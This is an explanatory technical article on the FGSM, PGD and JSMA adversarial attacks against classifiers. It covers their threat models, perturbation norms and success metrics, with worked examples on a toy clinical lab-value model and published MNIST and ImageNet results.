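# FGSM, PGD and JSMA: how three adversarial attacks compare, and what they do to clinical models

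## What an adversarial attack is and how its size is measured

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change is usually small, often too small for a person to notice. The model is most commonly an image classifier. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph or scan, and the model assigns the image to a different class even though it looks the same to a person.

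Computer scientists have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013 and have devised many ways to produce it. Three recur in studies of clinical models. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every feature of the input by the same small amount in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to only a few features.

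Someone might attack a clinical model to get a particular diagnosis on record. Researchers also attack models to learn how badly they can fail, because an attack searches directly for failures that random testing can miss. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

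### A classifier and its gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a probability for each class. The features are pixel brightnesses in an image, and may be ages, diagnosis codes or lab results in a health record. The model combines them using its parameters, mostly weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed.

A toy clinical model with four features is enough to show the parts. It estimates the probability of a disease from four lab values, each rescaled so that 0 is the lowest value in the permitted range and 1 the highest. Its weights are (4, −2, 1, 0.5), and it adds a constant, the bias, of −1.5. For a patient with the values x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) the score is

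z = 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.5

and the logistic function turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 0.62. The model reports disease whenever p exceeds 0.5, which is to say whenever the score is above zero. Suppose that this patient does have the disease. The model is then right, though not by much.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on one input. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a patient with the disease is −ln p, about 0.47 here. It would be 0.69 at p = 0.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list with one slope per weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and computes the gradient with respect to the input. In the toy model, the slope for feature i is −(1 − p) × wᵢ, so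 the input gradient is about (−1.51, 0.76, −0.38, −0.19). The signs show that the loss rises if the first lab value goes down or the second goes up. A small change in the first value has eight times the effect of the same change in the fourth, because its slope is eight times as large.

Neural networks also have an input gradient, which can be computed efficiently with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The toy score is linear, so its four slopes keep the same proportions whatever the patient's values are. But in a deep network, the gradient describes only the neighbourhood of the current input, and its direction may change after a short step.

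### What counts as success, and for whom

Definitions of an adversarial example vary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three. Under "prediction change", the model's prediction on the altered input must differ from its prediction on the original. Under "corrupted instance", it must differ from the true label of the original. Under "error region", it must differ from the true label of the altered input, which allows for changes so large that the right answer itself changes. They note that the three are nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small changes. The definitions can differ more for a clinical model that is right about 75% of its patients. For the other quarter, a change that corrects the diagnosis is an adversarial example under prediction change but not under corrupted instance.

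Researchers state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into knowledge, goals and capabilities. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Black-box attackers do not have the parameters. Some can query the model and see the probabilities it outputs, some see only the predicted class, and some cannot query it at all.

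FGSM, PGD and JSMA all need the gradients of some model. FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss, while JSMA uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one entry for each pair of input feature and output class. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can use those of another model. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a black-box attacker can build a surrogate that imitates the target, run a white-box attack on the surrogate, and submit the results to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. A grey-box attacker, who knows the target's architecture but not its weights, still has to train a surrogate but can use the same architecture.

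A model that is robust against a white-box attacker is also robust against a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse. White-box results are therefore the right test of a model's worst case, but a poor guide to what an outsider could do to software running in a hospital.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) observe in *Adversarial Examples* that this distinction disappears with two classes, since there is only one wrong answer. The direction of the error still matters a great deal in medicine, where a false negative means a missed disease and a false positive means a diagnosis of a disease the patient doesn't have. With many classes, the result of a targeted attack also depends on which wrong class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural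 Networks*, tested their attacks with a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one, and reported all three results.

The last part of a threat model is the permitted change. FGSM, PGD and JSMA act on a finished model and tamper only with its input, never with the training data. Two formulations are common, as Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. One fixes a perturbation budget ε and looks for the altered input x′ that does most harm within it:

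maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where J is the loss, y the true label and the double bars a measure of size. The other fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest change that produces it. FGSM and PGD belong to the fixed-budget kind. JSMA alters features until the model gives the chosen answer or the number of altered features reaches a ceiling, so it often stops well short of what it was allowed. A success rate means little without these particulars. *Physical AI*, a survey from 2026, *Physical AI* (2026), warns against comparing success rates directly across threat models or objectives.

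### Three norms and two pixel scales

Write δ = x′ − x for the change, with one entry per feature. Three norms, or measures of length, are in general use:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), the largest change to any one feature

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length

L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of features with δᵢ ≠ 0

If someone lowers the toy patient's first lab value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the change has an L∞ size of 0.1, an L2 length of about 0.14 and an L0 count of 2. (L0 is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.) Carlini and Wagner class FGSM as an L∞ attack and JSMA as an L0 attack. PGD has several versions, most often L∞ and sometimes L2. For colour images, the L0 count depends on whether each colour channel is counted separately. JSMA's inventors counted them separately, so one fully altered pixel counts as three changes, whereas Carlini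 and Wagner prefer to count it as one.

The value of ε also depends on the scale of the features, so it gives the size of an attack only when the scale is also reported. Digital images usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and most software divides this by 255 before the image enters the model. On the resulting 0-to-1 scale, ε = 0.004 is about one grey level (1/255) and ε = 0.031 is about eight (8/255). Some models use other scales. The best-known picture from Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which would be nearly two grey levels on the 0-to-1 scale but was one level on the scale used by their network, GoogLeNet.

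Storing images as whole-number grey levels also limits how small an attack can be. A shift of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale is about a quarter of a grey level, so rounding removes it completely. An attack that small can work only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers straight into the model. Carlini and Wagner rounded their altered images before counting successes and said that earlier work had largely ignored the problem.

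None of the norms measures how noticeable a change would be to a radiologist. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited but defend their use because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, although withstanding those changes is little evidence of robustness to anything else.

### Measures of damage

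Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 scans correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 800. The 200 scans it already had wrong stay wrong. Accuracy under attack, the share of all attacked inputs that the model still gets right, is 20%, down 60 percentage points from 80%. The attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks, counts only the inputs that the model got right before the attack, so it is 600 out of 800, or 75%.

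Other papers use different denominators. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples, which gives 60% if only the new errors count. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define the "fooling rate" as the share of adversarial images that the model misclassifies. This gives 80% if the 200 old errors are among those images. The same attack on the same model can therefore score 60%, 75% or 80%, depending on the definition. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues also divide by all inputs.

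When the success rate covers only inputs that the model first had right, a simple identity links the measures:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In this example, accuracy under attack is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Subtracting accuracy under attack from 100% gives the success rate only for a model with perfect clean accuracy, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes, and clinical models seldom have that. Points lost can also mislead, because a weak model has fewer to lose. A model that falls from 60% to zero loses the same 60 points as the one above, which fell from 80% to 20%, even though the attack succeeded on every input the weaker model had classified correctly.

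All these figures also depend on the strength of the attack. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. No attack tries every change, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a looser bound. Results at a single budget can also mislead. Dong and colleagues compared defended models and found that the one that looked more robust could change with the budget or the number of steps, so they recommend plotting accuracy against ε as a curve.

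### Why budgets in different norms do not convert

A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for medical classifiers, has 50,176 features. The table gives the size of three changes to such an image, with pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale and assuming that no pixel is unable to change because it is already black or white.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at ε = 1/255: every pixel moves by one grey level | 0.004 | 0.88 | 50,176 |
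| One pixel switches from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% of the pixels (501) switch from black to white | 1 | 22.4 | 501 |

The L2 length of the FGSM change is √50,176 × 1/255 = 224/255, slightly smaller than that of a single white dot. By L∞ the change is 255 times smaller than the dot, and by L0 it is 50,176 times larger. Because the norms rank the two changes differently, no fixed conversion factor can translate one norm into another. Changing even 1% of the pixels by the full range is a large change in L2. To reach the same L2 length by moving every pixel equally, FGSM would need an ε of about 0.1, or 25 grey levels.

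L∞ cannot distinguish small from large changes to yes/no features. If a health record codes each diagnosis as 0 or 1, and the altered record must do so too, an L∞ budget below 1 allows no changes, while a budget of 1 lets the attacker change every diagnosis. Carlini and colleagues suggest using L0 for such data.

Even within one norm, what a budget means depends on the size of the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and measured the attacks by mean squared error, which is the squared L2 length divided by the number of features. For one network design trained to resist attack, the error needed to fool it on 90% of vegetable-seed pictures fell thirtyfold, from 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. They conclude that larger inputs are easier to attack. Converted to L2 length, however, the thresholds are about 2.9 and 3.2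 (the pictures are in colour, with three features per pixel), so the larger pictures needed slightly more change in total, though far less per pixel.

Experiments are consistent with the arithmetic. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) compared attacks under L∞, L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes). At the budgets it used, none of the changes found by the L1 attack met the L∞ limit, or vice versa. In two of the four cases, however, every change found by the L2 attack also met the L∞ limit.

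Some papers have tried to match budgets fairly across norms. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proposes choosing L∞ and L2 budgets so that the regions they allow have equal volume. This cannot be extended to JSMA, because the set of changes that touch only a few features has no volume in the full space, just as a line has no area. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, complain that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily, and they match by effect instead. For each norm, they set the budget that reduces a model's accuracy to a third of its clean value. Their norms run from L1 to L2, but the idea would also work for a count of altered features. Because the damage is equal by design, this method can compare only how large or how visible a change each attack needed, not which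 attack does the most damage.

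## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method grew out of an attempt to explain a discovery that was then a year old. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had shown that image networks misclassify pictures after changes too small to see. They found the changes by numerical search. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, write the problem as finding the altered input x′ that minimises

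c × ‖x′ − x‖₂ + J(x′, t)

where t is the wrong class that the attacker wants and the constant c sets how much a large change counts against the result. An optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS does the searching and keeps every pixel within its valid range. A single run may end on an image that does not fool the model, in which case the attacker adjusts c and tries again.

This worked, but it was too slow to run repeatedly during training. Nobody knew why adversarial examples existed, either. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Many researchers had suspected instead that deep networks were extremely nonlinear, and that adversarial examples might therefore lie scattered through the space of possible images in tiny pockets that ordinary test data almost never hit. That view didn't easily explain why shallow models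 with no hidden layers were vulnerable too, or why an example made for one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data.

### The linear explanation

If an attacker adds a change δ to the input x of a linear model with weights w₁ to wₙ, the score moves by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose that no feature may move by more than ε. The attacker gets the largest rise in the score by raising every feature with a positive weight by ε and lowering every feature with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which equals εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of features. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the L∞ size of the change stays at ε.

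The change in the score grows with the number of pixels. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each pixel changes by one grey level (ε = 1/255), the score moves by 0.03 on a 28 × 28 image (784 pixels) and by 1.97 on a 224 × 224 image (50,176 pixels). The larger change is enough to lower a two-class model's probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights were equally large and each pixel of the larger image moved up or down by one grey level at random, the typical change in the score would be 224 times smaller (the square root of 50,176).

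The argument assumes that the weights stay about the same size as the number of input dimensions, n, grows. If the average weight shrank as 1/n, the effect would not grow.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for an attack derived for a linear model to work on them too. Engineers prefer components that behave linearly over much of their range, because networks built from them are easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged.

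### Deriving the attack

The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss J most without moving any feature by more than ε. For a deep network, this is a hard problem. FGSM replaces it with an easy one by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the input near x:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the input gradient. The first term is fixed. The others do not interact, and each feature has its own limit, so the attacker can choose every δᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. A feature with a slope of exactly zero stays where it is. Together these choices give

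x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the gradient g and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1, −1 or 0. The straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

The method discards the size of each slope because the L∞ limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker therefore has no reason to change any feature by less than the full amount, even one that matters little. An L2 limit applies to all the features together, so the best step would follow the gradient, with larger changes where the slopes are larger. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call this L2 version the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*.

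The formula can push a pixel below black or above white, so the attacker has to clip the result to the valid range (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). If the formula would darken a pixel that is already black, clipping leaves that pixel unchanged and it contributes nothing to the attack.

### The attack on the toy model

The toy clinical model had the weights (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and gave a patient with the disease a score of 0.5. The input gradient was (−1.51, 0.76, −0.38, −0.19), so its signs are (−1, +1, −1, −1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first, third and fourth lab values by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1:

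x′ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) + 0.1 × (−1, +1, −1, −1) = (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3)

The new score is

z = 4 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.25

The probability falls from 0.62 to 0.44, and the model no longer predicts the disease. The score drops by 0.75, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 7.5).

The score has to fall by 0.5 to change the diagnosis, and it falls by 7.5 for each unit of ε, so the threshold is ε = 0.5/7.5, or about 0.067. FGSM is designed to increase the loss, which doesn't guarantee an error. With ε = 0.05, for example, the loss would increase, but the score would drop only to 0.125 and the probability to 0.53, so the diagnosis would still be right.

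On a model like this one, no other change within the same L∞ limit raises the loss more than the FGSM change. FGSM's approximation of the loss underestimates the rise at ε = 0.1, giving 0.28 instead of 0.35. This error doesn't affect the choice of δ, because the score is linear and the loss always rises when the score falls. Linearity also means that every patient with the disease gets the same change, whatever their lab values, apart from any clipping.

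### The first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). The simplest target was a logistic regression model, the same type as the toy model, which told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM raised the error rate to 99%. The table shows this result and those for four other models.

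| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Shallow softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (deep, built from linear pieces) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network (strongly nonlinear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
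| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These results come from small networks in 2014, and the perturbation budgets were large. On MNIST's 0-to-1 scale, an ε of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, a plainly visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so a person can still read the digit. That argument would not apply to an X-ray, where the shades of grey hold the diagnostic information. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

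The RBF network's row is the most informative for the linear explanation. Its units respond only to inputs close to a learned centre, so its confidence falls sharply as an input moves away from the training data. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but with almost no confidence. Averaging several models helped much less. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used the gradient of only one member.

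### Is the linear explanation right?

Goodfellow and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence. They moved one MNIST digit steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's score for each class. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They also checked whether different models make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was only 54.3%. If models trained on the same task learn similar weights, they will share vulnerable directions, which would also explain why transfer attacks work.

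*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "generally accepted", but a more direct test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gave evidence against it. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The test used an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through that space crosses from one region into the next. On several networks, lines in the FGSM direction crossed more regions than lines in random directions, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

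A count of crossings does not show how sharply the slope changes at each one, so the network's output could still be nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions. The result challenges the claim that near-linearity is why adversarial examples exist, but it matters much less for FGSM itself, which only needs most of the gradient's signs to stay correct for the length of one step. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proves that if ε is so small that no ReLU in the network switches on or off, the network acts as a linear function throughout the step and FGSM is certain to raise the loss. How small ε must be depends on the network and the input, and the step may well be too short to change the prediction.

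### Cost and the targeted version

FGSM needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. This is roughly as much computation as one training step on the same image, without the weight update. An attack that repeats the FGSM step ten times takes about ten times as much computation. FGSM's speed also made it practical to train models on adversarial examples.

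A targeted version needs two changes to the formula. The attacker replaces the true label with the desired wrong class t, and subtracts the step, so as to lower the loss for that class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

In the toy model, which has only two classes, the targeted attack gives the same result as the untargeted one. The loss for the answer "no disease" has the gradient 0.62 × (4, −2, 1, 0.5), and subtracting its signs lowers the first, third and fourth values and raises the second.

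The targeted and untargeted versions differ when there are many classes. An untargeted attack often ends on a class close to the true one. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found such errors uninteresting on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the network might confuse two breeds of sled dog. They instead aimed for the class the network considered least likely, but used repeated small steps rather than FGSM's single step.

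### Why a larger ε does not always do more damage

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states the usual expectation that a larger ε gives a higher success rate. Ignoring clipping, this must hold for a linear model, because increasing ε keeps moving the score in the same direction. It may not hold when the loss is curved, because FGSM always takes the full step without evaluating the loss at the new point.

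A model with a single lab value is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the middle of the range is healthy and that both high and low values indicate disease, as with potassium in the blood. Let the score be

z = 20(v − 0.5)² − 0.2

so that the model reports disease when v is more than 0.1 away from 0.5. A patient with the disease has v = 0.65 and a score of 0.25. The slope tells the attacker to lower v. With ε = 0.1, v becomes 0.55, the score is −0.15 and the attack succeeds. With ε = 0.3, v becomes 0.35, which is as far below the middle as the patient started above it. The score is 0.25 again and the diagnosis is correct. The attacker was free to stop at 0.5, where the score is lowest, but FGSM jumped straight over it.

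Something similar happens in real networks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets, starting from ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32, and fell to almost zero only as ε approached 128. By then the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too, so this drop is little evidence of a better attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a similar plateau on ImageNet, with error rates of around 63–69% for budgets between 2 and 32.

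Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked the same type of network with budgets from 1 to 40 and found that, with full access to the model, FGSM's success rate fell once ε was large. They attribute this mainly to the assumption of linearity, which breaks down over long steps. On 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% at ε = 16, while ten smaller steps within the same budget succeeded on all of them. A successful change was therefore available even for the images on which FGSM failed. When they used the altered images in a transfer attack on a different network, however, success kept rising with ε.

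Accuracy under FGSM is most erratic in models trained on FGSM examples of one fixed size. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) plots this accuracy against ε for a model trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, so the larger perturbation did less damage. Such a model can score better on FGSM examples than on clean images while its accuracy under repeated steps is close to zero. The likely reason, described in *Make Some Noise* (2022), is that the loss has peaks very close to the clean image, and the full step follows the gradient towards a nearby peak but overshoots it.

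## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only the few features with the most influence. It finds them using the sizes of the slopes, which FGSM discards. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it to limit the number of altered features (the L0 size of the change). They expected it to suit inputs that are harder to tamper with than images, such as malware files. JSMA is a targeted white-box attack that works without the network's training data.

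### The Jacobian and the saliency map

The gradient of the loss has one slope per feature, while the Jacobian has one for each combination of feature and class. Its entry for feature i and class j is ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output for class j changes as feature i increases. An attacker who wants the model to predict class t can check whether increasing a feature raises the output for t and whether it also raises the outputs for other classes. Papernot and colleagues considered this much more powerful than following the gradient of the loss.

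A saliency map gives each feature a score for its influence on a prediction. Researchers first used such maps to visualise what a network responds to. JSMA's version needs two numbers for each feature: aᵢ, the slope of the target class's output, and bᵢ, the sum of the slopes of all the other outputs. The score is

S(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0

S(i) = 0 otherwise

The first condition excludes features whose increase would lower the target class's output, and the second excludes features whose increase would raise the sum of the other outputs.

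The attacker uses this map to choose which features to increase. A second map, used to choose which features to decrease, reverses both sign conditions, so aᵢ must be negative and bᵢ must be positive, and the score is |aᵢ| × bᵢ. The attacker chooses one of the two maps at the start and uses it throughout.

### Probabilities or logits

Most networks first compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. An attacker can take the Jacobian of either the logits or the probabilities, and the choice matters.

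With two classes and probabilities, one class loses exactly what the other gains, so bᵢ = −aᵢ. The two sign conditions become one, and the score becomes

S(i) = aᵢ × |−aᵢ| = aᵢ²

The attack then picks the steepest feature that has the right sign. This holds for any number of classes, because the other probabilities together always fall by as much as the target's rises. The targeted loss, −ln Fₜ, has the slopes −aᵢ/Fₜ, which rank the features in the same order. With probabilities, then, the Jacobian adds nothing to the gradient of a targeted loss, and JSMA differs from FGSM only in how it uses the slopes.

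Logits do not have a fixed sum, so the second condition has a real effect when the attack uses them. Papernot and colleagues used logits in their experiments and found that the softmax step produced extreme slopes and made the saliency maps less accurate. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F. They criticize JSMA-Z for treating all changes in the logits as equally important. If brightening a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack would not select the pixel, even though that class had no chance of being predicted.

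### The loop

The attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Find the pair of features with the highest joint saliency.
3. Change both features by a fixed amount θ, and drop from the search any feature that has reached the end of its range.
4. Stop if the model now gives the target class, if the number of altered features has reached a limit Υ, or if no features remain. Otherwise go back to step 1.

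For each pair of features (p, q), the attacker adds their slopes to get α = aₚ + a_q and β = bₚ + b_q, then picks the pair with the highest score, −αβ, among those with α > 0 and β < 0. Papernot and colleagues search for pairs because few single features meet both conditions. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a high score of 26.55. By the argument above, this problem can arise only with logits.

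JSMA usually sets θ, the change it makes to each selected feature, to +1 or −1. On a 0-to-1 scale, this moves a feature straight to its maximum or minimum, and in a record of yes/no diagnosis codes it would switch a code on or off. Each feature therefore changes at most once.

### One lab value instead of four

In the toy clinical model, the patient starts with a score of 0.5 and a disease probability p of 0.62, and the attacker wants the answer "no disease". The slope of the "no disease" probability with respect to input i is −p(1 − p)wᵢ, which gives about (−0.94, 0.47, −0.24, −0.12) for the four inputs.

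In the decreasing version, the first, third and fourth values qualify, with saliencies of 0.88, 0.06 and 0.01. If the attack changes one feature at a time, it picks the first value and lowers it from 0.5 to 0:

z = 4 × 0 − 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.5

The probability falls to 0.18 and the attack stops after one round. The change was much larger than necessary. The first weight is 4 and the score had to fall by 0.5, so lowering the first value by just over 0.125 would have been enough. FGSM needed a change of only 0.067, but to all four values.

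The increasing version also works. Only the second value qualifies, and raising it from 0.4 to 1 brings the score to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33. Searching for pairs would change more values than necessary here, since the decreasing version would set both the first and third values to 0, although the first alone is enough.

Full-range changes are riskier when the model is curved. In the potassium model, where high and low values both indicate disease, the score slopes upward at v = 0.65, so the attacker lowers v. With θ = −1, v drops to 0 and the score rises from 0.25 to 4.8, which corresponds to a 99% predicted probability of disease. JSMA then removes the feature from the search and the attack fails, although lowering v by 0.1 would have succeeded.

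### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 99.41% accuracy. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, for 270,000 attacks in total. They used the version that increases pixel values, with θ = +1, and let it change up to 14.5% of the 784 pixels. At two pixels per round, this allows 56 rounds and 112 changed pixels.

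The attack produced the chosen digit in 97.10% of cases. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. A higher limit on the number of changed pixels would have added few successes. If all 32 pixels had gone from black to white, the L2 norm of the change would have been about 5.7. The FGSM attacks on MNIST at ε = 0.25 had an L2 norm of 7 before clipping, so the two attacks made changes of similar size by this measure.

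The decreasing version succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attacks, with 3.62% of the pixels changed. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink also removes information that the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken. With the increasing version, the digits 0, 8 and 9 were easy to produce and 1 and 7 were hard, as one might expect of an attack that can only add ink.

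Papernot and colleagues also showed digits to people recruited online. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% when JSMA had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. The researchers concluded that people could not perceive the changes, but they had asked participants which digit they saw, not whether the image looked altered. The results show only that the digits stayed readable. The changes, white specks on a black background, are not hard to see.

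### Cost

A backward pass gives the slopes of one output with respect to every feature. The full Jacobian therefore takes one backward pass per class in each round, which means 10 for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. An attacker with a fixed target needs only two, because the saliency formula uses only the target's slopes and the sum of the other classes' slopes. One pass on the target's output gives the first, and subtracting it from a pass on the sum of all outputs gives the second.

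The search for pairs is usually the larger problem. An input with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Input | Features | Pairs to compare in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| Greyscale image, 224 × 224 | 50,176 | about 1.3 billion |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion |

The pair search was feasible on MNIST, where Papernot and colleagues generated each example in less than a second. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet. Their images had 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, and they estimated that each round would take 2³⁶ operations, or about 69 billion, which is roughly the number of ordered pairs. They reported that success fell dramatically without the pair search, so they recorded both JSMA-Z and JSMA-F as failing on every ImageNet image.

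That 0% reflects the algorithm's computational demands and does not measure whether ImageNet networks can withstand changes to a few pixels. These demands are also avoidable for JSMA-F. With probabilities, the joint score of a pair is (aₚ + a_q)², so the best pair in the increasing version is always the two features with the largest slopes, which can be found in one pass through the list.

### Variants

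The simplest variant, which is the general algorithm in the original paper, changes one feature per round. This removes the search over pairs, but with logits the attack often runs out of features that meet both conditions.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) introduced two other variants of JSMA. The non-targeted variant lowers the output of the true class and stops at any misclassification. Maximal JSMA considers every class, and both increases and decreases in feature values, in each round, then makes the change with the highest saliency. It needs the full Jacobian, but the attacker no longer has to choose a target class or a direction.

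Wiyatno and Xu compared the variants on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using only images that the networks had classified correctly and setting no limit on the number of changes. On networks without an effective defence, maximal JSMA changed an average of 14.1 features on MNIST, against 17.9 for the original increasing attack. It changed more features than the original on Fashion-MNIST (18.8 against 17.5) and CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). The comparison favours the original attack, because Wiyatno and Xu ran it against every wrong class and kept only the easiest, while maximal JSMA needed a single run.

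They also tried smaller steps, with θ = 0.1 and the change to each feature capped at 0.5. On MNIST, maximal JSMA then changed about twice as many pixels (31.5 instead of 14.9), but the L2 norm of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71. The usual θ = ±1 therefore alters fewer features but changes each one more.

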